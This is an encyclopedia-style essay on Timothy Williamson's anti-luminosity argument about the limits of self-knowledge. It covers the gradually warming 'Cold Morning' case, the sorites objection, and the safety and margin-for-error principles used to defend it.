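# Anti-luminosity: limits on an agent's knowledge of its own states

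## What it means for a state to be luminous

In epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, a state is luminous if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that they are in it. Pain is the standard candidate. A person in pain may be too busy to notice it, but it is hard to see how they could attend carefully to how they feel and still have no way of knowing that they are in pain. Anti-luminosity is the view that almost no state is luminous, not even pain.

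Timothy Williamson opened the debate in *Cognitive homelessness* (1996) by attacking the idea that there is a realm of phenomena in which nothing is hidden from us. Later writers usually discuss the version of his argument in chapter 4 of *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), which uses the example of a person who warms up too slowly to notice the change. As Berker notes in *Luminosity Regained*, Williamson also used the result in that book to answer an objection to his claim that knowing is a mental state. The objection was that people can always tell what mental state they are in, but cannot always tell whether they know something. If people cannot always tell what mental state they are in, then sometimes being unable to tell whether they know something does not set knowing apart from other mental states.

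### The mind as open to its owner

Anti-luminosity arguments attack an old view of self-knowledge. Descartes imagined a powerful demon that deceived him about everything outside his own mind but, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* recounts, he thought it could not deceive him about the mind's own contents. He might not be seeing or hearing anything real, but "I certainly seem to see, to hear, and to be warmed." Locke wrote that nobody can "perceive, without perceiving that he does perceive". Taken literally, this means that self-knowledge accompanies every sensation and thought, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) Locke more likely meant only that we are always conscious of our thoughts and sensations. Gilbert Ryle rejected the old view but gave it its best-known image, in a line that Smithies uses as the epigraph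 to *Mentalism and Epistemic Transparency*. On that view, mental processes are "phosphorescent, like tropical sea water", and the light they give off makes them visible.

Williamson calls such a realm a "cognitive home", a place where everything lies open to view. People can still make mistakes there, through wishful thinking or bad reasoning, and they can be ignorant of something because the question never occurred to them. But they could always correct the mistake or remove the ignorance.

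These allowances matter because much of the older evidence against Descartes concerns failures of those kinds, such as the jealous lover who does not admit to jealousy. In a well-known experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four pairs of stockings and asked people which was the best. The pairs were identical, yet people preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position when they explained their choice. They were wrong about why they chose as they did, which leaves open how well people know what they are feeling at the moment. Wilson later conceded that people have privileged access to the causes of those responses that the conscious self produces. Defenders of self-knowledge have also narrowed their claims to avoid such examples. Roderick Chisholm, for instance, held only that someone who is in a conscious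 state, and who reflects on whether they are in it, will form a justified belief that they are. Luminosity is a similarly narrow thesis, so a counterexample to it needs a person who remains ignorant of their own state despite their best efforts to know it.

### The usual candidates

Sensations, such as being in pain or feeling cold, are the leading candidates for luminous states. Appearances are also strong candidates. A traveller in the desert may be unable to tell whether there is an oasis ahead, but it is natural to think that the traveller can at least tell that there appears to be one. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, counts desires among the paradigm cases.

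De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, describes belief as a long-standing candidate for luminosity, both in the history of philosophy and in recent work, and doubts that an argument against the luminosity of knowledge carries over straightforwardly to belief. One reason to think that belief is luminous comes from Sydney Shoemaker. Something is badly wrong with a person who thinks "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining", and a rational person avoids such thoughts. Shoemaker argued that a rational person can avoid them only because, when they believe something, they also believe that they believe it.

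The remaining candidates have less to do with feeling. Michael Dummett claimed that a speaker who attaches a meaning to each of two words must know whether those meanings are the same. On his view, if I use "sofa" and "couch" with the same meaning, I can find this out without consulting anyone else. Berker adds facts about what one's evidence includes and what it is rational for one to believe or do. Rationality is a candidate because it seems unfair to call a belief irrational when the thinker could not discover, even on reflection, what makes it so. Access internalists build a similar idea into their theory of justification.

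Few philosophers have explicitly defended all of this. Berker says that Chisholm came closest, and that most internalists are committed to some luminosity claim. The list of candidates for luminosity may also be too short. In *Luminosity in the stream of consciousness*, Jenkins (2018) objects that the debate has focused on states, such as beliefs and sensations, and neglected things a person does in thought, such as judging and deliberating, which seem to him at least as good candidates. For example, if I lose track of the fact that I am working out the quickest way home, plausibly I have stopped working it out.

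### Cases, conditions and being in a position to know

Williamson's definition of luminosity fits all of these candidates and uses two terms, "case" and "condition". A *case* is a possible situation with a designated subject and time. Anna at noon today is one case, and Anna at noon today, had she stayed in bed, is another, since merely possible situations count too. A *condition* is something that obtains or fails to obtain in each case. We pick out conditions with clauses such as "that one feels cold", where "one" refers to the subject of the case and the present tense refers to its time. To take Berker's example, the condition that one has hands obtains in a case if and only if the subject of that case has hands at the time of that case. Being in a given mental state is a condition, and so is a word's having a certain meaning for one.

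The third ingredient is being *in a position to know*. Someone is in a position to know something if they would know it after doing what they could, from where they are, to settle the question. A driver too absorbed in the traffic to notice her headache does not know that her head hurts, but she is in a position to know it, because nothing stops her and she would know if she turned her attention to it. Being able to find out is not enough. A person who could learn the score of a match by going next door is not yet in a position to know it, because they are in the wrong place. The notion is also factive, meaning that one can be in a position to know only what is true. Williamson grants that it is somewhat vague, and mostly blames philosophers who blurred it while defending the claims he attacks.

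A condition C is *luminous* when, in every case α in which C obtains, the subject of α is in a position to know at that time that C obtains.

Most conditions are uncontroversially not luminous. Having hands is one example. People nearly always know that they have hands, but Berker observes that someone who is blind and paralysed might have hands and be in no position to know it. Because the definition covers every case, a single exception refutes a claim of luminosity, however rare it is. Denying that a condition is luminous is therefore a weaker claim than it may seem. Someone who denies that pain is luminous can accept that people in pain almost always know that they are.

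The definition needs two qualifications. First, an animal may be in pain but lack the concept of pain, which would make it a trivial counterexample to luminosity. One can exclude such cases by considering only subjects who have the concepts they need to ask whether the condition obtains. Second, whether a person knows that a condition obtains can depend on how they describe it. Being a drinker of water and being a drinker of H₂O are the same condition, since they obtain in exactly the same cases, but a person who has never heard of hydrogen can know that they drink water without knowing that they drink H₂O. Knowing that a condition obtains therefore means knowing it under the description being used.

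There are also *trivial* conditions, which obtain in every case or in none. A condition that never obtains is luminous by default, because no case can be an exception. A condition that always obtains may also be luminous, if one thinks of it under a simple enough description. An example, on a suitably narrow view of what a case is, is the condition that one exists. Williamson therefore claims only that almost no conditions are luminous, and Jenkins reports that he dismisses the exceptions as "curiosities".

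### Luminosity and infallibility

Luminosity is close to several older theses about self-knowledge, whose names vary between writers. The closest is *self-intimation*, which some philosophers call omniscience. It says that anyone in the state actually knows that they are in it. Gertler (2008), in *Notes to Self-Knowledge*, describes luminosity as only somewhat weaker, because it requires the ability to know rather than actual knowledge. The difference matters in David Armstrong's example of a truck driver who "comes to" after hours on a dark road and realises that he has been driving without any awareness of what he was doing. He was steering and watching the road, so he must have been in some conscious state, but he did not know it at the time. If Armstrong is right, the state was not self-intimating. It could still have been luminous, because the driver might have known he was in it had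 he stopped to consider the matter.

A person is *infallible* about a state if believing that they are in it guarantees that they are, whereas luminosity requires that being in the state guarantees that they can know they are. Merlo, in *Privileged access without luminosity*, draws the same contrast by distinguishing the availability of our mental states to us from the authority of our beliefs about them.

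An example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses against infallibility can, with some additions, show that luminosity and infallibility are each possible without the other. Kate's therapist tells her that she resents her mother. She believes him, but he is wrong, so Kate is not infallible about resentment. Now suppose that Kate would recognise any resentment she did feel as soon as she reflected on it. Resentment is then luminous for her despite her mistake, because she had no resentment to miss. Suppose also that Kate has a brother who could never falsely believe that he resents someone, but who recognises his resentment only when it is intense. He does not recognise milder resentment however long he reflects. He is therefore infallible about resentment, but resentment is not luminous for him.

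Kate went wrong by listening to somebody else, and one may object that the interesting claim concerns beliefs formed by introspection, that is, by attending to one's own mind. Paul Churchland gave an example against this version too. Interrogators briefly press a hot iron to a captured spy's back nineteen times, then secretly use an ice cube the twentieth time. The spy expects pain so strongly that, Churchland suggested, he will at first believe he is in pain. One could insist that the spy in this thought experiment really is in pain for a moment. But even if Churchland is right, the example counts only against infallibility, because the spy believes he is in pain when he is not. A counterexample to luminosity needs someone who is in pain and cannot know it.

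Because the two theses are independent, Williamson's conclusion can only partly undermine the Cartesian picture. Merlo notes that a person who is no longer sure whether they feel cold can suspend judgement. They might then feel cold for a while without being in a position to know it, yet never hold a false belief about how they feel.

### Knowing whether a state obtains

Smithies calls a condition *transparent*, or strongly luminous, if one is always in a position to know whether it obtains. This is stronger than luminosity because it also requires that, when the condition does not obtain, one is in a position to know that it does not. "Strongly luminous" is the safer label, since other philosophers use "transparency" for self-intimation, or for the different idea that we learn what we believe by considering the world rather than ourselves.

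Being awake could be luminous without being strongly luminous. Perhaps anyone who is awake is in a position to know that they are awake, but someone in dreamless sleep is plainly not in a position to know that they are asleep. Any strongly luminous state is also luminous, however, so an argument that a state is not luminous is also an argument that it is not strongly luminous. Dummett's claim about meaning is of the stronger kind, because his speaker must be able to recognise when meanings differ as well as when they are the same.

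### Knowing as a luminous state

Knowing something is a condition like any other, since it obtains in some cases and not in others. One can therefore ask whether it is luminous. The *KK principle* is the claim that it is: whoever knows something is in a position to know that they know it. The name comes from epistemic logic, where "K" stands for "one knows that" and the simplest form of the principle reads

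Kp → KKp.

Jaakko Hintikka argued for the principle in 1962, in one of the first formal systems of this logic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* explains that he later stressed that he meant a very strong concept of knowledge, on which one knows something only if no further inquiry could give one reason to stop believing it. The simple form faces an obvious objection when applied to everyday knowledge, because young children know many things before they have the concept of knowledge, and so cannot know that they know them. The version in terms of being in a position to know avoids this objection if we again restrict it to subjects who have the relevant concepts.

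Even then the principle is less appealing than the claim that pain is luminous. Reliabilists hold that knowledge is roughly true belief that comes from a reliable process. A person may form beliefs by a reliable process without having any idea that it is reliable, and introspection will not tell them. On this theory they have knowledge, but they may have no way of knowing that they have it. Like all claims of luminosity, the principle is also one-sided. It does not require that people who fail to know something can find out that they fail. That would be too much to ask, because someone taken in by a good enough illusion fails to know and cannot tell.

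## The argument from gradual change

Anna wakes at dawn feeling freezing. The room warms so slowly that she notices no change in how she feels from one millisecond to the next, but by noon she feels hot. All morning she does nothing but attend to her sensations and ask herself whether she feels cold. At dawn she is sure that she does. Her confidence gradually falls, and by noon she firmly believes that she does not.

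This is Williamson's main example, which Srinivasan calls "Cold Morning". Berker reports that Williamson picked feeling cold because he thought it as good a candidate for luminosity as any. Weatherson (2004), in *Luminous Margins*, notes that Williamson thinks luminosity fails even among "physically and psychologically feasible" cases. The example is an ordinary one, so a defender of luminosity cannot reply that it needs an exotic kind of mind.

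### The four premises

Divide the morning into milliseconds. Let a₀ be the case of Anna at dawn, a₁ the case of Anna one millisecond later, and so on up to aₙ, which is Anna at noon. If dawn is at six o'clock, n is 21.6 million. The argument has four premises:

- *Luminosity*: for every case aᵢ, if Anna feels cold in aᵢ, then she knows in aᵢ that she feels cold.
- *Margin*: for every case aᵢ before noon, if Anna knows in aᵢ that she feels cold, then she feels cold in the next case, aᵢ₊₁.
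- *Dawn*: Anna feels cold in a₀.
- *Noon*: Anna does not feel cold in aₙ.

Luminosity guarantees only that Anna is in a position to know that she feels cold when she does. But she is already doing all she can to settle the question, so whenever she is in a position to know, she does know. Berker considers a small worry about this step, that making up one's mind may take longer than a millisecond. He responds by keeping the number of cases the same and lengthening the time between them. He also has Anna's feelings change in tiny jumps and hold steady in between, so that they do not shift while she is deciding. At one second per case, the warming would take 250 days, which is longer than anyone could concentrate. But the argument works with fewer than 21.6 million cases, as long as there are enough to make each step too small for Anna to notice.

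Margin is the margin-for-error principle applied to this example. Anna is almost as confident that she feels cold in each case as she was in the one before. If she no longer feels cold in the later case, her confidence there is misplaced, and Williamson infers that her confidence a millisecond earlier was not reliable enough for knowledge.

Suppose that all four premises are true. Anna feels cold in a₀ (Dawn), so she knows in a₀ that she feels cold (Luminosity), and therefore she feels cold in a₁ (Margin). She then knows in a₁ that she feels cold (Luminosity), so she feels cold in a₂ (Margin). After n rounds, we conclude that she feels cold in aₙ, which contradicts Noon.

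At least one premise is false. Dawn and Noon only repeat parts of the story, so Luminosity or Margin must be false. Williamson rejects Luminosity, but the contradiction alone does not force this choice. As Berker points out, someone who finds Luminosity more compelling than Margin can instead use Luminosity to argue that Margin is false.

### Which cases Anna cannot know about

A shorter series of eleven cases, a₀ to a₁₀, illustrates Williamson's choice. Suppose that Anna feels cold in every case from a₀ to a₆ and in none after that. If she knew in a₆ that she felt cold, by Margin she would feel cold in a₇. She does not feel cold in a₇, so she does not know in a₆ that she feels cold, even though she does feel cold and is attending as closely as she can. She may know it in a₅, because she still feels cold in a₆.

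| | a₀ to a₅ | a₆ | a₇ to a₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Anna feel cold? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can she know that she feels cold? | Margin allows it | No | No, since it is not true |

Margin sets an upper limit on what Anna knows, but it does not guarantee that she knows she feels cold in a₅, or even in a₀.

One use of Margin was enough here because I stipulated which case was the last one in which Anna feels cold. On a real morning, nobody can say which millisecond that is. The long chain of steps doesn't require us to know, since it shows that Anna's knowledge fails somewhere without showing where. Anna couldn't identify the last case herself, because she would have to know that she feels cold in it, and Margin rules that out.

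The argument rules out very little of Anna's self-knowledge. Weatherson observes that the argument's counterexamples to luminosity are always borderline cases of the condition. A *boundary case* is a case like a₆, in which a condition obtains although it fails to obtain in a very similar case. In the full series of 21.6 million cases, the argument guarantees only one boundary case in which Anna feels cold without knowing it, and that case lasts a millisecond. The true margin may well be wider. If knowledge in one case required that she still feel cold two cases later, she would not know that she feels cold in a₅ either. But even with a wider margin, at dawn, when she is freezing and far from the boundary, she would still know that she feels cold.

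### Extending the argument to other conditions

The argument relies on only one fact about feeling cold, that a person can go from feeling cold to not feeling cold in steps too small to notice. Berker explains that a parallel argument can be made for any condition with a series of cases like this. For pain, the series can begin with an agonising pain that slowly subsides until the person feels nothing. For appearances, he suggests someone who sees a computer clearly and whose eyesight then gradually blurs. Near the point where a computer no longer appears to be in front of them, there will be a case in which one still appears to be there but they cannot know that it does.

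Meanings change gradually too. Williamson describes two synonyms that drift apart as a difference in tone grows into a difference in application. I might at first find "couch" slightly more casual than "sofa", and years later apply "couch" only to shabby sofas. If the argument works, at some point the words still had the same meaning for me but I was not in a position to know it, a possibility Dummett denied.

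The argument also applies to rationality. A detective may start with excellent reasons to suspect the butler and lose them bit by bit as small doubts accumulate. At some point it is still rational for her to suspect him, but she cannot know that it is. Berker stresses that this result would hold for any sense of "rational". Defining a special kind of rationality whose demands are always accessible to the thinker would not avoid it, because a gradual change can also take a belief from rational to irrational in the new sense.

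*Anti-luminosity and anti-realism in metaethics* applies the argument to normative properties, such as being wrong. If a series of acts leads by tiny steps from the clearly permissible to the clearly wrong, some facts about which acts are wrong must be unknowable. The paper argues that, with two exceptions, anti-realist theories need not challenge the argument, even though they deny that there are moral facts independent of our attitudes.

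The claim that pain is luminous covers every possible case of pain, including pains that fade slowly. Examples of abrupt change, such as a cramp that may vanish in an instant, therefore do not save the claim.

A few conditions escape the argument. Trivial conditions obtain in every case or in none, so no series of cases can lead from one in which they obtain to one in which they do not. Srinivasan adds *eternal* conditions, which always obtain if they ever do, such as the condition that a volcano erupts in Iceland in 2150. If this condition obtains at dawn, it also obtains at noon, so Anna cannot pass gradually from a case in which it obtains to a later case in which it does not. But a condition can escape the argument without being luminous. Nobody today is in a position to know whether a volcano will erupt in Iceland in 2150, and Srinivasan notes that Williamson sketches a separate reason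 for doubting that eternal conditions are luminous.

### The charge that the argument is a sorites paradox

A *sorites* paradox gets from an obvious truth to an obvious falsehood by many small steps. A man with a full head of hair is not bald, and it seems that losing one hair cannot make him bald if he wasn't already. But if he loses his hairs one at a time, it follows that he is still not bald when he has none left. Philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong, but they agree that a man with no hair is bald. The argument about Anna also uses a vague word, "cold", and many small steps, so perhaps it is just another sorites and shows nothing about knowledge.

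Wong (2008), in *What Williamson's anti-luminosity argument really is*, makes this charge. He points out that Margin follows from the claim that people know only what is true and the claim that if Anna feels cold in one millisecond, she also feels cold in the next. The second claim is a typical sorites premise, of the kind Weatherson calls *Tolerance*. Together with Dawn, it implies that Anna feels cold at noon, without any appeal to luminosity. If Margin seems true only because Tolerance does, then the contradiction is an old puzzle about vague words and gives us no reason to abandon luminosity. According to Puczyłowski (2014), in *A Remark on Luminosity*, Wong also doubts that Williamson can accept Tolerance. Williamson holds that vague words have sharp boundaries but that we cannot know where they are. On that view, Anna stops feeling cold at a precise millisecond, so Tolerance is false.

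Williamson replies that Margin differs in form from a sorites premise, because "knows" appears only in its antecedent, the "if" part. If Anna knows in a₀ that she feels cold, Margin implies that she feels cold in a₁, but not that she knows it. Applying Margin again requires her to know in a₁ that she feels cold, and only Luminosity can supply that. In the series of eleven cases, Tolerance is false, because Anna feels cold in a₆ and not in a₇. Margin can still be true throughout the series, provided that she no longer knows in a₆ that she feels cold.

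The reply is correct as far as it goes. Weatherson's presentation of the argument makes this especially clear. Luminosity and a principle like Margin jointly *entail* Tolerance, which is incompatible with gradual change, so Williamson derives Tolerance from his opponent's view and then rejects it, rather than assuming it. But as Weatherson also says, Margin does not deserve acceptance just because it doesn't lead to paradox by itself. Many people find Margin plausible when they first hear it, but Berker warns against trusting this reaction, because most people also find it plausible that one hair cannot make the difference between being bald and not being bald. Margin therefore needs independent support. Srinivasan objects that Wong overlooks the support Williamson offers, which comes from the idea that knowledge must be safe from error and does not use Tolerance.

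One way to test the charge is to remove the vagueness and see whether the argument still works. Srinivasan stipulates a condition with a sharp boundary. A person is in it if and only if she has at least 100 units of some feeling. Suppose Anna has exactly 100 units, so she is clearly in the condition. A moment later she will have slightly less than 100 units and will no longer be in it, but she will be disposed to believe that she still is. Srinivasan concludes that Anna's belief at 100 units is too unreliable to be knowledge. If this is right, Anna is ignorant because her beliefs are too coarse to track small changes in her feelings, and this ignorance would remain even if "cold" were perfectly precise.

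Puczyłowski applies a similar test to a burning candle and reaches the opposite conclusion. Because "tall" is vague, he replaces it with "tall\*", which means taller than half the candle's original height. There is then an exact moment at which the candle stops being tall\*. He argues that an attentive observer with accurate tools can know that the candle is tall\* during the last millisecond that it is tall\*, and that the principle corresponding to Margin is therefore false. He suggests that vagueness was the source of the problem.

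I think the candle example supports Srinivasan instead. A candle 20 centimetres tall that burns for eight hours loses about seven millionths of a millimetre every millisecond. An observer who relies on her eyes cannot detect that, and if she stopped believing that the candle is tall\* at the right millisecond, it would be by luck. Puczyłowski's observer does better because he gives her accurate tools, "possibly" including measuring apparatus. Both observers apply the same precise word to the same candle and differ only in how finely they can tell its heights apart. Whether they can know therefore depends on their powers of discrimination, the factor Williamson appeals to.

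The most developed version of the charge, in Zardini's *Luminosity and vagueness* (2012), takes account of the difference between Margin and Tolerance. Zardini considers ways of making the vague words precise, but argues that Margin may still get all its plausibility from an underlying sorites premise. He argues that Williamson's defence of Margin, which reasons about Anna's slowly falling confidence, commits the same fallacy as sorites reasoning. He also constructs a formal model in which a person reliably knows that a condition obtains right up to the point where it stops obtaining. The dispute is then about the defence of Margin rather than the form of the argument. The sorites charge fails if that defence works for a sharply bounded condition, but Zardini is right if it works only because we move from one level of confidence to the next without noticing where we have to stop.

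### Cases that are neither true nor false

So far I have supposed that in every case Anna either feels cold or does not. Some philosophers think that vagueness leaves gaps, so that in the middle of the morning it is neither true nor false that she feels cold. Suppose that, in the series of eleven, "Anna feels cold" is true up to a₆, neither true nor false in a₇ and a₈, and false in a₉ and a₁₀. Margin still implies that Anna does not know in a₆ that she feels cold, because it is not true in a₇ that she does. But if in a₇ she believes that she feels cold, her belief is not false either, so it is less obvious that the possibility of such a belief should prevent her from knowing in a₆.

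The epistemologist Jonathan Vogel thinks that a nearby belief that is untrue but not false should not count against knowledge. Srinivasan recounts his example of a baseball umpire who calls each pitch a ball or a strike. The umpire is right about every clear pitch, however close, but occasionally calls a ball on a pitch that is too close to call even on a replay. Vogel's intuition is that the umpire still knows the right answer about all the clear pitches. Srinivasan disagrees, because a pitcher who suffers from one of the other calls can fairly say that the umpire was mistaken. The pitch was not a ball, even if nobody could blame the umpire for calling it one. In her view, a nearby belief that is merely untrue undermines knowledge as much as a false one does.

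She also uses another of Vogel's examples. An urn contains some perfectly red chips and some borderline red ones. A chip is drawn, and before seeing it you believe that it will be red. It turns out to be perfectly red, but Vogel agrees that you did not know it would be red. So the possibility that a belief is untrue without being false can sometimes prevent knowledge. But you formed your belief without looking at the chip, whereas the umpire watches the pitch and Anna attends to the sensation. Someone who shares Vogel's view of the umpire can say that this makes the difference.

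Gaps might help luminosity in another way. In 2005, John Hawthorne and Williamson discussed how indeterminacy bears on the argument, and Zardini (2013), in *Luminosity and determinacy*, examines a version of luminosity designed to allow for it. If there is no fact of the matter about whether Anna feels cold in a₇, then she misses nothing by failing to know the answer. A defender of luminosity should therefore claim only that whenever Anna *determinately* feels cold, she is in a position to know that she feels cold. This blocks the original chain of reasoning. If Anna determinately feels cold in a₀, then she knows that she feels cold, and so by Margin she feels cold in a₁. But it does not follow that she determinately feels cold in a₁, so we cannot take the next step.

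Zardini does not think this saves luminosity. He argues that the reply depends on an understanding of determinacy that allows a new argument against the revised thesis. He derives a further argument from the connection between being mistaken and there being no fact of the matter. He concludes that, if the original argument is sound, Anna may be unable to know even a determinate fact about how she feels.

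### Knowing whether one feels cold

One can reject Williamson's argument and still think that people do not always know how they feel. In *Anti-Luminosity* (2009), Murali Ramachandran argues that four strategies for attacking luminosity that emerge from Williamson's discussion all fail. In a separate paper, *Anti-luminosity*, he again finds that the argument against the luminosity of feeling cold fails, but he offers what he describes as a simple refutation of the claim that one invariably knows *whether* one feels cold. The paper also presents a counterexample to the KK principle.

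These positions are consistent because knowing whether one feels cold requires more than luminosity. It requires strong luminosity, which Smithies calls transparency. With eleven cases, transparency would require Anna to know in a₆ that she feels cold and in a₇ that she does not, although she notices no change between them. Luminosity alone allows a stretch of the morning in which she cannot tell whether she feels cold.

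Puczyłowski also argues against this stronger thesis, in an attempt to avoid sorites reasoning. Suppose I always know whether I believe a given proposition p. If I do not believe p, I know that I do not, and I can infer that either I do not believe p or p is true. In other words, I know that if I believe p, then p is true. If I do believe p, I know that I do, and by similar reasoning I know that if p is true, then I believe it. So for every proposition, I know either that if I believe it, then it is true, or that if it is true, then I believe it. This makes me sound improbably well informed, and Puczyłowski thinks it is open to challenge. But in his proof an "if" sentence counts as true whenever its first part is false or its second part is true. So I can know one of these sentences just by knowing whether I believe p, which the thesis already said I knew, and the consequence gives the thesis's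 defenders no new reason to worry.

Giving up strong luminosity while keeping luminosity has its own problem. Suppose that for part of the morning Anna is unsure whether she feels cold, although she is attending as closely as she can. If feeling cold is luminous, then whenever she feels cold under these conditions she knows that she does, so she does not feel cold at any point while she is unsure. If Anna knew that feeling cold was luminous, she could then conclude that she did not feel cold by noticing that she was unsure.

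## Why knowledge is said to need a margin for error

If a friend correctly guesses which number you are thinking of, her belief is true, but she does not know the number. Berker explains that this is because she could easily have made the same guess while you were thinking of a different one. He gives a similar explanation for a man who believes, out of pessimism, that his lottery ticket will lose. Even if it does lose, the man did not know that it would, because the balls could have bounced slightly differently and he would have been just as pessimistic.

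Luck can also keep a true belief from being knowledge when the belief is not a guess. Srinivasan imagines looking through a window and coming to believe, correctly, that it is raining. Unknown to her, a prankster has put a screen outside the window that projects an image of rain. She does not know that it is raining, because if the rain had just stopped, she would still have believed it was raining and been wrong.

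Because of examples like these, many philosophers think a belief amounts to knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. They call this requirement *safety*, and Williamson uses it to defend Margin, the premise that Anna knows she feels cold in one case only if she also feels cold in the next. In the last millisecond in which she feels cold, her belief that she feels cold is true. But if she could easily have held the same belief a millisecond later, when it was no longer true, she is in much the same position as the person at the window.

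Williamson often states the requirement in terms of reliability, but Weatherson argues that neither ordinary sense of "reliable" supports Margin. Sometimes the word just means "true", as when a hopeless informer's tip turns out to be reliable. Philosophers usually mean something closer to "true in a wide range of circumstances", but a belief can be reliable in that sense and still be false on a particular occasion. Its reliability in one case therefore doesn't guarantee that it is true in the next.

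Safety is a better candidate, though it is demanding. Weatherson describes someone with normal eyesight who sees a leopard in good conditions and believes that a leopard is nearby. Several cheetahs with a rare mutation also live in the area, and she would have mistaken any of them for a leopard. If knowledge requires safety, she does not know that a leopard is nearby. Weatherson considers the worry that this concedes too much to the sceptic, but replies that most perception is not like this. When he looks at his table, nothing around him might easily be mistaken for a table. He accepts that knowledge requires some kind of safety, but disputes which kind.

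### Two readings of safety

Weatherson distinguishes two things that "safe" might mean:

- *Content-safety*: a belief is safe if and only if its content is true in all similar cases.
- *Belief-safety*: a belief is safe if and only if the belief itself is true in all similar cases in which the person holds it.

In the earlier series of eleven cases, Anna feels cold from a₀ to a₆ and not afterwards. Her belief in a₆ that she feels cold is content-safe only if she also feels cold in a₇, whatever she believes there. For the belief to be belief-safe, she must only avoid believing in a₇ that she feels cold when she does not.

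Content-safety directly implies Margin. Cases a₆ and a₇ are very similar, so if Anna knows in a₆ that she feels cold, she must feel cold in a₇. But content-safety is implausible as a condition on knowledge, because it allows lucky guesses and excludes ordinary perception.

Weatherson describes a man who luckily guesses that 193 plus 245 is 438. He is right, but he does not know the answer. His guess is content-safe, because what he believes is true in every possible case. To explain the fault in the guess, Weatherson identifies the man's belief with the part of his brain that realises it. The man is bad at carrying hundreds, so the same part of his brain could easily have realised the false belief that the sum is 338. His belief is therefore not belief-safe. Someone who would rather not identify beliefs with parts of the brain can use a suggestion that Berker finds in Williamson, that knowledge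 also requires the person to avoid error in similar cases in which they believe a *similar* proposition.

In Berker's example, you look at a leaf on a nearby tree and correctly believe that you are seeing a green leaf. The leaf could have been brown, or could already have fallen, while nearly everything else stayed the same. If those cases count as similar to the actual one, your belief is not content-safe, and you do not know that you are seeing a green leaf. That conclusion is absurd, because you would not have believed that the leaf was green if it had been brown.

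One could reply that the case of the brown leaf is too different to matter. Berker answers that a winning lottery ticket differs from a losing one by far more than the colour of a leaf, so if that rules out the brown leaf, content-safety no longer explains why the pessimist lacks knowledge. The natural reason for ignoring the brown leaf is that you would have had a different belief about it. But if we ignore every case in which the person's beliefs are different, content-safety becomes the same as belief-safety.

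Mark Sainsbury proposed another version, *mechanism-safety*, which requires the mechanism that produced the belief to produce true beliefs in all similar cases. Without any claim about parts of the brain, it explains why a lucky guess at a sum is not knowledge, since guessing is an unreliable way to do arithmetic. But in a₆ a mechanism can produce the true belief that Anna feels cold, and in a₇ the same mechanism can produce the true belief that she does not. Weatherson concludes that only content-safety justifies Margin.

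### What belief-safety leaves open

Whether belief-safety counts against Anna depends on when she stops believing that she feels cold. If she still believes it in a₇, when it is false, then her belief in a₆ is unsafe, so she feels cold in a₆ without knowing it. If she stops believing it in a₆, while she still feels cold and is attending as closely as she can, then she does not know that she feels cold because she does not believe it. Feeling cold fails to be luminous in both cases, and the second does not require belief-safety.

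The remaining possibility is that her belief and her feeling end together. She believes that she feels cold in every case up to a₆, and in a₇ she neither feels cold nor believes that she does, so she never has a false belief that she feels cold. Belief-safety places no condition on a₇, because it concerns only cases in which she has the belief. It is therefore compatible with her knowing in a₆ that she feels cold, which would make Margin false.

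Berker sees a gap in Williamson's argument. He asks why we should assume that a person who warms up slowly, while attending carefully to how she feels, stops feeling cold before she stops believing that she does. He also objects that belief-safety is useless near noon, when Anna has long since stopped believing that she feels cold. Larrauri Pertierra (2024), in *Luminosity and Dispositions to Believe*, replies that the cases near noon do not harm Williamson's argument. Margin restricts only what Anna knows, and once she no longer believes that she feels cold, she does not know it either. The gap matters only at the moment her belief ends.

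Refining belief-safety does not close this gap. Williamson suggests that we should ignore errors with a very different basis, since a person who learns something by looking should not lose that knowledge because a liar might have told them the same thing when it was false. But this refinement still covers only cases in which the person holds the belief, and in a₇ Anna does not believe that she feels cold. A version that also covers beliefs in similar propositions helps Williamson even less. Berker suggests that as Anna warms up, she may replace the belief that she feels cold with the belief that she feels coldish, and by noon with the belief that she feels hot. Each replacement belief is true when she holds it, so it does not threaten her earlier knowledge.

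Belief-safety entails Margin if we also assume that whenever Anna believes in one case that she feels cold, she believes it in the next. This assumption seems a natural way to express the fact that she notices no change, but Berker points out that it is a sorites premise. Anna believes at dawn that she feels cold, so applying the assumption repeatedly implies that she still believes it at noon, which contradicts the story. If the defence of Margin depended on this assumption, critics such as Wong would be right that the argument exploits vagueness, though the vague word would be "believes" rather than "cold".

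Berker also considers the weaker assumption that if Anna *knows* in one case that she feels cold, she *believes* it in the next. This does not produce a paradox on its own, but he sees no reason to accept it. Someone can know something even if, in very similar circumstances, they would have suspended judgement or stubbornly believed the opposite. Perhaps knowing something requires that one not falsely believe it in similar cases, but it does not require believing it in all of them.

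### Dispositions to believe alike

Srinivasan replies that the actual morning is not all that matters. In the example of the screen, nobody ever had a false belief about the rain. The problem was that someone could easily have had one. Likewise, if Anna's belief happens to end at exactly the right millisecond, it may still be true that she could easily have gone on believing that she felt cold. Srinivasan therefore replaces the sorites premise with a principle about possible cases:

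If, in case aᵢ, Anna believes that she feels cold, then there is a sufficiently similar possible case, bᵢ₊₁, in which she also believes this and has exactly the same feelings of cold as in aᵢ₊₁.

Margin follows in four steps:

1. Suppose that Anna knows in a₆ that she feels cold. Then she believes it in a₆.
2. By Srinivasan's principle, there is a possible case b₇, sufficiently similar to a₆, in which her feelings are just as they are in a₇ and in which she believes that she feels cold.
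3. By belief-safety, this belief is true, so she feels cold in b₇.
4. Her feelings are the same in b₇ and a₇, and whether she feels cold depends only on her feelings. So she feels cold in a₇.

In the story Anna does not feel cold in a₇, so she did not know in a₆ that she felt cold. This does not affect her knowledge in earlier cases. Larrauri Pertierra quotes Anthony Brueckner and M. Oreste Fiocco, who summarize Williamson as reasoning that if the basis of Anna's belief cannot support knowledge at one moment, it could not have done so a moment earlier. If we applied that inference repeatedly, Anna would not know that she felt cold even at dawn. Belief-safety does not lead to this result, because only a nearby *untrue* belief prevents knowledge. Her belief in a₆ is unsafe but true, so it does not prevent her from knowing in a₅.

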